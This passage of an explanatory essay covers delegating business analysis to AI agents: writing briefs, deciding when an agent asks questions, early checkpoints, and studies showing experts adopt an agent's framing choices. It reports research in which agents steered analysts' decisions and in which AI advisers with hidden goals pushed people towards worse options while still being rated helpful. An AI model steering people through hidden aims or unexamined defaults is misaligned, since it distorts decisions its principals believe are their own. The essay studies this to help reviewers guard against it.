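Suppose the manager of the subscription company wrote only, "Find out which discount would best reduce cancellations. The customer records are in the folder." That brief would specify which options to compare, but not what the company is deciding. The table gives a longer brief for the same work, with invented details.

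| Part of the brief | What the manager writes |
|---|---|
| Decision and its owner | The head of customer retention will decide how to spend $200,000 this year so that we lose fewer customers. We now lose 10,000 a month. |
| Date | She decides on 14 March and needs the report by the 10th. |
| Options open | A discount is our first idea. Changes to billing, reminders and customer service are also possible. A general price cut is not. |
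| What would change the decision | We favour a discount because we believe most customers leave over the price. If fewer than half do, we will spend the money on something else. |
| Measure of success | Customers still paying after six months, per dollar spent. We chose six months because earlier offers only delayed cancellations. |
| Known constraints | We can't email customers who have opted out, and we can't change our payment provider this year. |
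| What the agent may redefine | You may add options and drop weak ones. Ask before you change the measure, the budget or the definition of a lost customer. |

The fourth line would have exposed the failed payments. To check whether fewer than half of the customers left over price, the agent would have had to sort all 10,000 by cause, and it would have found that 6,000 left after a payment failed. The manager doesn't need to suspect a payment problem to write this line. She only has to admit that the price explanation is a belief. If she can't think of any finding that would change the decision, she has probably already made it and can skip the analysis.

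The line about options lets the agent act on what it finds. If the brief allowed only discounts, the agent might mention the failed payments in a footnote and go back to comparing discounts. The constraints can narrow the question again, for example if the manager adds that another team is already repairing the card payments.

Explaining the reason for a measure helps the agent when the data don't fit the measure. Suppose the brief asks for results over six months, but the records cover only three. An agent that isn't told why the brief specifies six months may shorten the period. If it is told that earlier offers delayed cancellations, it can look for signs of delay, such as customers who leave as soon as an offer ends.

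Many people find it hard to write down what they want. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Participants didn't know how much detail the agents needed, and many felt they were gambling on getting the first message exactly right. One said of the agent, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Some wanted to choose their own flights because they couldn't explain how they weighed frequent-flyer miles against the number of stops and the time of day.

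The participants had never used agents before, and the tasks were simple, so experienced managers may do better. But a manager's preferences about a business decision can be as complicated as a traveller's. Shome and colleagues recommend templates because responding to a heading is easier than remembering everything unprompted. A request for a list of newsletter names, though, needs only one sentence, not seven lines.

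### Stating the problem or specifying the solution

The short brief names a solution and leaves the agent to work out the details, while the longer one states a problem and its purpose. The position paper *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) defends the second approach. It calls language "cybernetic" when it steers action and "epistemic" when it helps someone understand. An agent that receives an order without its reason can't tell which departures from the wording would serve the purpose and which would defeat it. A detailed specification also limits the result to its writer's first idea.

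In one of his examples, Lumbroso had revised his lecture slides so often that he had lost track of their structure. Without describing a design, he told an AI system in one sentence that he needed to see the rest of the session at a glance and his place in it. Three minutes later the slides had a horizontal strip that showed the parts of the lecture, marked the current one and let him jump to any other.

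The system already had a good deal of Lumbroso's earlier writing, including a specification for similar visual aids, so it worked from much more than one sentence. He calls this episode and two larger software projects illustrations, not controlled evidence. He reported on his own work and never tried the same tasks with detailed orders. He acknowledges that a skilled user with that much background material might have done well with either kind of brief.

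The evidence about people is better. Lumbroso cites a review of 23 experiments in which giving a reason for a request improved people's engagement and performance by a small to moderate amount, though he doesn't claim the result carries over to AI. In the user study, some participants divided a task into steps and sent only the first, and the agents treated that step as the whole task. A sentence about the purpose might have prevented this, but nobody tested it.

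*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) argues for tight specification. Park, an engineering researcher at Seoul National University, compares an agent to a well-educated recruit who starts work without a job description. Such an agent may use systems it should not use, fill gaps with guesses, and assume that a task is complete because a command ran. He proposes a written "Agentic Job Description" with five parts: the mission, the systems and people the agent deals with, the limits of its authority, the reference material it needs, and the evidence that will prove the work is done.

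Park gives the example of a travel assistant. An employee writes, "Prepare for my business trip to Busan next week." The assistant adds the company's limits on hotel prices and the employee's past preferences, and makes provisional bookings. It has to block a business-class ticket that breaks company policy, check the email system for booking confirmations, and get the employee's approval of the itinerary. This design and another for supervising industrial equipment exist only on paper, and Park is looking for partners to test the approach in real workplaces. Neither Park nor Lumbroso has measured whether the kind of brief he recommends produces better work.

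They disagree less than their different terms suggest. Park also wants the mission to describe an outcome, such as "prevent accident", rather than an action, such as "stop equipment". A brief can follow both by being strict about permissions, definitions and constraints while leaving the method and the options open, since being strict about the options is what caused the harm in the discount brief.

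A tightly specified brief can't cover problems the organisation hasn't noticed, a limit Park doesn't discuss. He attributes an agent's failures to the organisation supplying too little context, wrong information or poor criteria. But no one at the subscription company had noticed the failed payments, so no one could have put them in the brief. The agent needed enough freedom to find them. However, an agent that may redefine anything could spend the week studying product quality when the decision owner needs an answer about the budget. The last line of the longer brief limits how much the agent may redefine.

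### Setting authority and monitoring in advance

Tomašev and colleagues say that how much freedom an agent gets should depend on the task. Their framework lists eleven task characteristics: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, required resources, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Several of these correspond to the sorting questions in the previous section. Contextuality, for instance, covers how much background the agent needs and how sensitive that background is.

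The framework adds subjectivity, which matters for framing a task. A task is subjective to the extent that success depends on someone's preferences, such as whether keeping customers matters more than keeping revenue. Under the framework, a person specifies what counts as good for highly subjective tasks and comments on successive drafts.

Tomašev and colleagues also borrow two ideas about authority from research on human organisations. The first is the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for a difference in rank or experience so large that it hinders communication. A senior person may leave out details that a junior one needs, and the junior one may not dare to object. An agent that tends to please its user and follow instructions literally can also fail to object.

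The other idea is the "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. For current AI systems, this zone covers almost any request that breaks no safety rule, and the discount brief falls well inside it. Tomašev and colleagues want developers to build in "dynamic cognitive friction", so that an agent would notice when a permitted request is too ambiguous and would challenge it or consult a person. They don't test a way to achieve this. Meanwhile, a manager can at least invite objections by adding a sentence such as "If the data suggest that we're asking the wrong question, stop and tell me."

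Under the framework, the two sides agree on the agent's role, permissions and monitoring before work starts. The agent may have to follow a narrow specification exactly, or it may have authority to divide the goal into parts and pursue them. Its access can be as narrow as read-only permission for certain rows of a database. The person delegating can inspect only the final result or also the intermediate steps, which the paper describes as essential for long or critical tasks. Checking intermediate steps takes more work, but it can reveal that the agent has framed the question poorly before the rest of the analysis depends on that framing.

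The framework also recommends dividing a task until someone can verify each part. That makes execution errors easier to find, but as the example of falling sales showed, a set of answerable questions can leave out the one that matters. Much of the rest of the paper concerns future markets in which agents hire one another, which matters little to a manager delegating analysis to one agent.

### When a question is worth an interruption

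Even a good brief leaves gaps, and the agent has to decide which to ask about. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. It directs the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling their effects on the outside world. Choosing a poor measure of success has no side effect like deleting files. The manager therefore has to give the agent a rule for when to ask, because an agent that follows OpenAI's guidance may see no reason to ask about the measure.

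A simple one is to ask when:

chance that the assumption is wrong × cost of acting on it > cost of the interruption

Suppose a question takes 15 minutes of the manager's time, which costs the company $20. The agent assumes that the charts should show months. There is a 30% chance that the manager wants weeks, and changing the charts would cost $5. The expected loss from not asking is 0.3 × $5, or $1.50, which is less than $20, so the agent should use months and mention this assumption in the report.

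The agent also assumes that the lost customers chose to leave. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is wrong for most of them and the company would waste $100,000 on discounts as a result. The expected loss is 0.1 × $100,000, or $10,000, so the agent should ask. It should ask even if it is 99.9% sure, because the expected loss would still be $100, whereas a rule based on confidence alone would let it proceed.

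When deciding whether to ask, the agent should consider only the harm that the particular mistake would do. For example, it may be unsure whether to exclude 40 test accounts from the 10,000. The budget decision may be important, but 40 accounts are very unlikely to change it. Without this restriction, every small doubt in an important analysis would justify a question.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more exact version of the rule. An agent estimates how likely each interpretation of the request is, and how good its best action would be on average. It then imagines the possible answers to a question and works out how good its best action would be after each of them:

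net value of a question = expected value of acting after the answer − expected value of acting now − cost of asking

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. A question is worth nothing if every possible answer would lead to the same action. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions, on tasks that included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing an illness, worth 10. The tests used two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the cost of a bad business decision is harder to measure than points.

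Unlike the simple rule, the exact version also accounts for the chance that the answer won't help. If the agent asks whether customers chose to leave, the manager may reply that they left over the price, because that is what she believes. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that her answer would correct a wrong assumption. The question is then worth 0.1 × 0.2 × $100,000, or $2,000, before subtracting the $20. That still justifies asking, but the agent could settle the matter at almost no cost by checking the payment records. It should look for facts in the data first and save its questions for things that only people know, such as priorities, unwritten limits and work already under way.

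An agent can sometimes offer a draft instead of asking a question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on household tasks. It satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, where users could easily correct an answer, asking first often had no benefit by the method's estimate.

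This works well for the charts, since a manager who wanted weekly figures will say so on seeing monthly ones, but it works badly when the problem is framed wrongly. In these tests, a language model played the users, and the researchers had told it what the user really wanted. By contrast, the manager of the subscription company would see nothing to correct in a report about discounts.

To apply any of these rules sensibly, an agent needs some idea of how disruptive an interruption would be. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three descriptions of the user. One described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. *LHAW* reports that each question improved the result more when the user's time seemed more valuable. A manager can tell the agent which questions justify an interruption: "Ask me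 about anything that could change which option we choose. For everything else, make a reasonable choice and list it."

### A checkpoint after the first look at the data

Agents are poor judges of when to ask questions, so the brief should also say when to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at the consultancy PwC, 2026) measured how much the timing matters. The researchers removed one piece of information from each task's instructions, then supplied it after the agent had taken a set share of the task's usual steps. The table gives the average chance that an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

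| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of steps | After 30% | After 50% | After 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in short tasks with software tools | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, in short tasks with software tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, in code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 83% |

In the short tasks, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the steps did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but learning it after 30% gave little of that benefit. Every later step depends on the goal, whereas an agent can sometimes find a missing data source by exploring. In code repair, explaining the goal late still helped a lot.

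The numbers are rough because the first row comes from only 18 combinations of model and task. In a simulated company, the setting closest to office work, the timing of the goal made no clear difference. Agents there succeeded only 20% of the time even with full instructions, which left little room for any effect. The results support an early checkpoint but don't establish that 10% is the right moment for a business analysis.

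A reasonable time for a checkpoint is after the agent has opened the files, counted what is in them and compared the totals with the brief, but before it has compared any options. A checkpoint before the agent has opened any files would be too early. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, an agent that had read only the task description found few of the gaps.

At that point the agent should stop and send the manager a short note. The note restates the question, lists the framing choices and reports anything in the data that suggests a different question. For the subscription company it might read:

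> The question is how to spend $200,000 so that as many customers as possible are still paying after six months. Of the 10,000 customers lost each month, 6,000 left after a failed payment and 4,000 cancelled. A discount could keep only those who cancelled, so I propose comparing discounts with repeated payment attempts and reminders to update a card. I plan not to count customers who return within 30 days as lost, but they should count if the company pays to win them back. Can you confirm this choice? I will continue after you reply.

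The restated question lets the manager spot a dropped word or an unwanted substitution. She can see from the figures that the belief about price is wrong for most of the customers, early enough that changing the question takes only a few minutes. If the agent has five questions, it can put them all in the note and interrupt her only once.

The sentence about winning customers back follows Lumbroso's rule that every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it. His format for recording a choice has five parts: the options, the recommendation, the reason, the degree of confidence and the condition for changing it. People easily get the last part wrong. When Lumbroso checked ten such entries from his own projects, all ten gave the consequence of being wrong, such as a week of extra work, instead of a condition. The manager can check whether the company pays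 to win customers back, but "If this is wrong, we lose a week" doesn't help her decide whether the choice is wrong.

A progress log is a poor substitute for the note. Shome and colleagues found that important milestones were hard to spot in dense, uniform text. Some participants wanted frequent updates and others only the result, but people in both groups found the logs hard to read. One called the amount of information "almost overwhelming", and several wanted a way to pause or stop the agent. The researchers recommend letting users review the plan before work starts and adding checkpoints along the way.

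Relying on the manager to step in unprompted is also risky. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. Even experienced users let more than 90% of the agent's steps pass without intervening, and on complex tasks the agent paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. Programmers can often test the code afterwards, so they may have less reason to intervene than a manager whose report may answer the wrong question.

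For very uncertain work, Tomašev and colleagues prefer that people step in when a problem arises rather than at fixed checkpoints. This avoids pointless stops, but someone has to recognise the problem, and an agent that has accepted the wrong question may not. The brief can require both a first checkpoint and another stop if a later result contradicts the note, for example if the agent discovers that half of the 4,000 deliberate cancellations followed a faulty update to the company's app.

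## Reviewing the finished work: why experts adopt the agent's choices

A good brief and an early checkpoint settle some of the framing choices in an analysis. The agent makes the rest, and the reviewer is the last person who can question them before the decision owner acts. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial of 50 experts that Anthropic published in October 2026. The experts accepted most of the agent's choices, and few of them mentioned the agent when they explained those choices afterwards. The trial tested a common assumption, noted in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that an expert who works with an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

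### A coin flip for the agent's opinion

All 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect a measure has had. Each played the lead analyst of Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative that subsidises a voluntary advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service helped, then advise the board whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), but had not defined productivity.

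Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8. To reach a recommendation, they had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. The table follows Turner's (2026) description in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Harvest per hectare | Harvest per unit of operating cost |
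| Method of comparison | Compare farms' productivity, adjusting for differences between them | Compare how productivity changed over time in each group |
| Farms covered | The whole membership | Only enrolled farms |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Any of these framing choices could change the board's decision. Suppose the service raises the harvest by 6% on nine small farms and does nothing for one large farm that grows 90% of the crop. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 5.4%, which describes a typical member, and the service passes the board's test. It fails if farms are weighted by production, because the cooperative's total harvest rises by only 0.6%.

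For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the participants, to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. Since the favoured option was picked at random, any tendency among participants to choose it had to come from the agent.

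### How often the analysts followed

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin express this as an effect of 72 percentage points, which is the difference between the share of participants who chose an option when the agent favoured it (about 86%) and the share who chose it when the agent favoured the alternative (about 14%).

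In 77% of decisions, the agent named its option before the participant had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when participants had already chosen a side, 60% of them switched if the agent disagreed. That was 53 percentage points more than when it agreed, which implies that only about 7% switched without being contradicted.

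The agent's opinion about the final recommendation had a smaller estimated direct effect, 17 points. If the opinion had no direct effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 7% of such trials (p = 0.069), so the result neither establishes a direct effect nor rules one out. The researchers also tested whether the agent led people to recommend a policy at odds with their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but this result was also too uncertain to rely on (p = 0.110).

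However, the agent didn't need to influence the recommendation directly. The four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. By the end of the analysis, the participants had an estimate and the board's threshold, which left little to decide. A reviewer who checked whether the recommendation followed from the estimate would usually have found that it did. The 82% comes from an exploratory analysis with about three participants for each of the 16 possible combinations of flips, so another trial could produce a noticeably different figure.

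Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked for their reasons, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

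A reviewer who asks an analyst to justify a choice may therefore hear a good argument that came from the agent. The argument is no worse for that, and the analyst may sincerely believe it. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't tell whether their participants were convinced or just went along with the agent.

### When following is reasonable

Both options were defensible in these decisions, so nobody in the trial made a mistake by following the agent. Someone who knows statistics but has never worked in farming may sensibly accept the first reasonable suggestion and save an hour of reading about crops.

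Working with the agent may even have improved the analyses. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. But the coin flips determined only which options the agent favoured. Unless people were also randomly assigned to work with or without AI, the two groups may have differed in skill, training or effort, which could explain part of the gap.

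Following the agent was a problem in this case because the choice of measure belonged to the board. Farmers who pay for their own fertiliser may care much more about harvest per unit of cost than about harvest per hectare. The participants let a coin decide which measure to use. Since so few of them mentioned the agent, a real board would have assumed that its lead analyst had weighed the two measures.

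In ordinary work, no coin flip decides which side the agent takes, so its own preferences do, and they are very consistent. When the researchers ran the agent without telling it to take a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If it had chosen at random, any particular set of five would have come up in about 3% of runs. Two departments that ask the same model the same question may therefore agree only because the model has a default, and a manager might easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. The researchers warn that such defaults could create a false consensus among teams.

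That test doesn't measure how hard an agent argues when nobody has told it to take a side. An agent that mentions its choice in passing might persuade fewer people, or just as many, since the participants often didn't ask about the alternative to a decision.

KIberblick lists other limits. The trial used one task with synthetic data, the participants were new to the subject, and nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. A manager who has run customer retention for ten years probably has firmer views about how to measure it. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but a trial with 50 people could miss a moderate difference, for example between junior and senior analysts.

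The researchers also registered their analysis plan publicly only after 17 participants had begun. Registration stops researchers from choosing their tests after seeing the results, and registering late weakens that protection. The 72-point effect would stand out under almost any test, but the late registration is a reason for more caution about borderline results such as the 17-point one.

The trial also did not include a human adviser with the same hidden preferences. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In anchoring, the first number or proposal in a discussion pulls later ones towards it. A confident colleague who speaks first might have as much influence as the agent did. If so, the reason to worry about agents in particular is that one model is used in thousands of companies, whereas a colleague influences one team.

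People also follow advice that is bad for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI adviser. One option was designed to be the best. Advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse one multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight, and 76% to 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful. Because these advisers were meant to mislead and the participants weren't experts doing their jobs, the experiment can't be used to predict how analysts respond to an honest agent. But it gives some reason to doubt that people would notice if an agent chose the wrong option.

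### A model that predicts its own definition

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which accepting the agent's first proposal was usually a mistake. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, software engineering, product management and design, think aloud as they worked with GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. (This is a different team from the Ma and colleagues who tested agents on database questions.)

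The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, so that managers could decide whether the feature was worth developing. The company had given job applicants several days for the same task. The data did not record who had left, as the brief warned, so participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving and explain what the model could and couldn't prove.

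When the researchers gave the agent only the brief, it built the stand-in from some columns of the data and then predicted it from the same columns. For example, it might label everyone who spends less than five hours a week in meetings as likely to leave, and then train a model that uses hours in meetings. The model's accuracy would be 90% or more, but the report would answer a useless question, because it would only show how well a program can recover a rule it made up. Statisticians call this label leakage. The data forced every participant to choose a stand-in, so that was a framing choice, but predicting it from the same columns was an execution error.

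Fifteen of the 20 participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had label leakage. None of those 11 participants noticed, including four whom the researchers classed as experts based on self-reported data-science experience. Only two people, both experienced data scientists, noticed or deliberately avoided the problem.

Participants who left more to the agent tended to finish more of the task but understand the work less. The researchers scored each person's involvement from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (the person stays fully involved). On a scale from −1 to 1, involvement correlated at −0.59 with how complete the work was and at +0.73 with how well the person understood it afterwards. One designer sent only two messages, the first containing the whole brief. The resulting notebook, a document combining code, results and text, had every required part, but the designer couldn't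 explain how the model worked.

Experts more often broke the task into steps, explored the data before modelling and challenged the agent's results. Four people, all experts, reviewed the agent's output critically, and their work earned 62% of the available points for validity. The work of the nine who reviewed the output only superficially earned 52%. But the critical reviewers' work was less complete, averaging 16% for completeness against 79% for the superficial reviewers.

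Ma and colleagues conclude that participants who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but their evidence for this is much weaker than for the difference in understanding. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% on validity and the others 51%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. The time limit also made careful work look worse than it would in an office. With a full day, the four critical reviewers might have produced notebooks that were both complete and sound, though the study can't confirm that.

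Experts didn't always pay attention either. When asked about their own work afterwards, three of the eight experts showed no understanding of it. One had passed the whole job to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reading the result.

### Expertise and success in ordinary use

A much larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and linked knowledge of a subject to better results with agents. A language model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. Novices' sessions ended in success that could be verified from the transcript, such as by passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Knowledge of the task also mattered more than having a job in software, since in sessions that produced code, the success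 rates for all ten of the largest occupations were within seven percentage points of the rate for software professionals.

Success in that study means users accomplished what they set out to do, so a framing failure could count as a success. The expertise rating depends partly on whether the user corrects the agent or the agent corrects the user. If a session goes badly for other reasons, the user may look less expert than they are.

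The same analysis attributes about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, to people, whereas in the trial the agent's opinion settled most of the analytical decisions. The two findings may be compatible, because most of the sessions in the analysis involved software, where users usually arrive with a plan, and it isn't always clear from a transcript whose preference a decision reflects. If the agent recommends harvest per hectare and the analyst replies "yes, use that", both took part in the decision, but it has to be counted as either the agent's or the analyst's.

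### What people catch in someone else's report

In these studies people worked alongside the agent, but many reviewers see only the finished product. A second exercise by Ma's team is closer to those reviewers' situation. The same 20 professionals, working without AI, had to improve a plan and assess a flawed notebook that analysed how the use of an AI tool related to the way employees collaborate.

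More than half of the participants raised most of the flaws stated openly in the notebook. For example, 70% objected that the analysis left out employees who had not adopted the tool. Almost nobody found flaws that required comparing a statement with the evidence for it. The notebook contained correlations as close to zero as −0.005, alongside an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean. No participant pointed out that the data showed no relationship.

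The excluded employees are a question of scope, so people can find fault with how an analysis is framed when the report states the framing. If the discount report had said "This analysis covers only customers who chose to cancel", a reviewer might well have asked how many other customers the company was losing. But the exercise had only a handful of planted flaws, and the researchers caution that skill at it may not carry over to a full task.

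### Whether a finished look lowers scrutiny

"Workslop" is a recent name for AI-generated work that looks complete but is low quality. A popular explanation for why people accept it is that they check polished documents less carefully. The results of Ma and colleagues fit this explanation, since the participants who reviewed only the surface had some of the most complete notebooks.

These findings also fit other explanations. People who let the agent do most of the work got complete notebooks they had little part in making, so they might have reviewed an ugly draft just as superficially. Some participants looked closely and still found nothing. Two designers read the agent's output line by line, and one said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Both scored 38% on validity, below the average for surface reviewers. They lacked the knowledge to spot problems, and a rougher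 draft would not have supplied it.

Ma and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism, in which the agent adds material faster than a person can understand it, and with limited time the person never catches up. One participant found the code hard to follow, let alone fix, when the agent produced a lot of it at once. This would happen with a plain text file as much as with a well-designed report.

To separate the explanations, researchers could randomly give reviewers either a rough or a polished version of the same flawed analysis, with identical content. Reliably detecting a drop from 50% to 35% in the share of reviewers who catch the flaw would take about 170 reviewers per group. Without such a test, the advice to ask agents for rough drafts is only a guess, though it is easy to follow.

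### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer may agree with a report because both relied on the same source. Suppose the reviewer at the subscription company starts with no opinion, then reads an exit survey in which most customers complain about the price. She now thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that most customers leave over the price. The agent's report reaches the same conclusion from the same survey. If she treats the report as separate evidence of equal strength, she triples the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. But there is only one survey, so the odds should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. An exit survey reaches only people who cancel on purpose, so neither she nor the agent could have learned about the failed payments from it.

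Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, calls this mistake correlation neglect and models it mathematically for decisions with two options. When people neglect the overlap between their own information and the AI's, a more capable AI can make them less accurate. A simple way to find the overlap is to ask what the agent read that the reviewer didn't.

The same paper also has evidence that people trust AI too little. On ChatBench, a data set of people answering questions with help from a model, AI raised accuracy by 21 points, yet users gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The models were GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8b, both now old.

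The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Someone who has already worked out an answer to a factual question has a reason to defend it, but the analysts in the trial had often not formed a view on how to weight farms. If that explains the difference, telling reviewers to trust agents less would be a poor remedy. They might start to reject correct calculations and still accept a framing choice they never considered. No study has tested this explanation, and comparing these two studies can't confirm it because they used different tasks, people and measures.

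### Habits for a reviewer

The evidence most strongly supports changing what a company accepts as proof that someone has reviewed the work. Confidence is poor proof, because in the study of 20 professionals, people who trusted AI more were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their results were no better. People also misjudge their own involvement. Seven of the 12 novices stayed less involved than they had said they would, and none stayed more involved. Someone who accepted every choice the agent made can still sign off on the work, sincerely say "I checked it" or justify the choices fluently.

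A reviewer learns more by asking the person who ran the analysis to explain, without looking at the report, what the main measure counts and which data went into it. The designer with the complete notebook could not have answered these questions. Ma and colleagues used similar questions to measure understanding, and recommend a short live discussion when employers or teachers assess work done with AI. A good answer is weaker evidence, because someone can understand an analysis thoroughly without asking whether it serves the decision.

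The notebook exercise also supports having the agent state its framing choices in plain sentences near the start of the report. Turner, a data scientist, suggests putting this request in a file of instructions that the agent reads before each job, and also asking it to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. A list alone may not help much, because participants in the trial remembered most of the choices and had followed the agent anyway. It is more useful if it goes to someone who cares about the answer, such as the cooperative's board, which could have said in a minute whether it meant harvest per hectare.

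Reviewers can also write down their own question and measure before opening the report. At the subscription company, that might be "Why are customers leaving, and who is still paying after six months?" KIberblick recommends the habit because reviewers then anchor on their own view first. The trial gives some indirect support for this. Of the participants who had already taken a side, 40% kept it against the agent's advice, while only 14% of all choices went against the agent. But those who took a side first may have known more. No one has randomly assigned people to write down their view, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

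Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin propose that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. The agent in their study argued for one side only and seldom explained why an expert might prefer the other. The proposal follows from that, but no participant worked with an agent that argued both sides. Analysts who hear both might think harder about the choice, or they might pick whichever method they used last time.

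Asking the agent to check itself did little good in the one study that observed it. Two participants with complete notebooks tried this, one by having agents criticise each other and one by asking whether the work met all the requirements, but neither learned of the label leakage. The researchers had the same problem when they used a language model to help grade the notebooks. The human graders changed only 15 of its 160 scores, but most of those changes concerned the validity of the predictive model, where the language model had sometimes missed the leakage. A second model can save a reviewer time on a checklist, but its approval is weak evidence that the work is free of a flaw the first model tends to produce.

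Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reports on interviews with 17 researchers, who wanted to know whether an agent's answer was right, which sources it had left out, and whether it had used the method they asked for. Asking about omitted sources is sensible because an omission leaves no visible error in the text. But the researchers were describing what they wanted, and since the novices overestimated their own involvement, we can't assume that people will do what they intend.

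All of this takes time. The participants who understood their work well completed less than half as much as the others in the 30 minutes. Herdağdelen and colleagues advise organisations to decide which choices need a person's judgement and to set aside time for them. For the subscription company, those would be the measure of success and the causes of the losses, while the agent can choose the chart colours. Even an attentive reviewer can't tell from the report how much a choice mattered. Someone has to rerun the analysis with the other option to find out.

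## Testing the question before the decision

A company can test the question behind a report before it acts on the answer. The cheapest test takes five minutes and a notepad, and the most expensive takes six people an hour. In the invented figures used earlier, an agent misframes 5% of analyses, acting on a wrong frame loses $200,000, and an hour of someone's time costs $80. A test then saves:

saving per analysis = 0.05 × share of framing failures that only this test catches × $200,000

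The table gives the share at which each test starts to pay for itself.

| Test | Effort | Cost | Share it must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the question and the expected answer | 5 minutes | $7 | 0.07% |
| State what would have changed the decision | 10 minutes | $13 | 0.13% |
| Rerun the analysis with other framing choices | 15 reruns and an hour of reading | $105 | 1.1% |
| Have someone else frame the problem | 2.5 hours | $200 | 2% |
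| Imagine that the decision has failed (a premortem) | 6 people for an hour, and 20 minutes to prepare | $510 | 5.1% |

The shares are low because the decision is large. If a wrong frame cost only $20,000, the premortem would have to catch about half of all framing failures. Nobody has measured the real shares, and investigating false alarms also takes time.

### Write down the question and the expected answer

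Before opening the report, the decision owner writes one sentence stating the question she needs answered and another stating the answer she expects, including a number. Then she looks in the report for the question the agent answered and compares it with her own.

At the subscription company, the head of customer retention might write, "How should we spend $200,000 to lose fewer customers? Probably on a discount, which should keep about 5,000 of the 10,000 we lose each month." The report compares only discounts, so it answers a narrower question than hers. It also forecasts that the best discount will keep 1,500 customers. She'll want to know why that is so far below her guess, and looking for the reason leads her to the 6,000 customers who never chose to leave. If she hadn't written down her guess, 1,500 might have looked like a good result.

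Kimball's engineer discovered his error only because one result fell far outside the range of a printed table. Writing down the expected result beforehand makes smaller discrepancies noticeable.

The test fails if the decision owner shares the mistaken belief in the brief. She'll write "Which discount works best?" and find that the report answers that question. A forecast close to her guess may also make her less careful. No study has tried the test on agents' reports, although in the trial where experts adopted an agent's choices, those who had already taken a position resisted more often. The test takes only five minutes, so it is worth doing even if it rarely catches a mistake.

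### State what would have changed the decision

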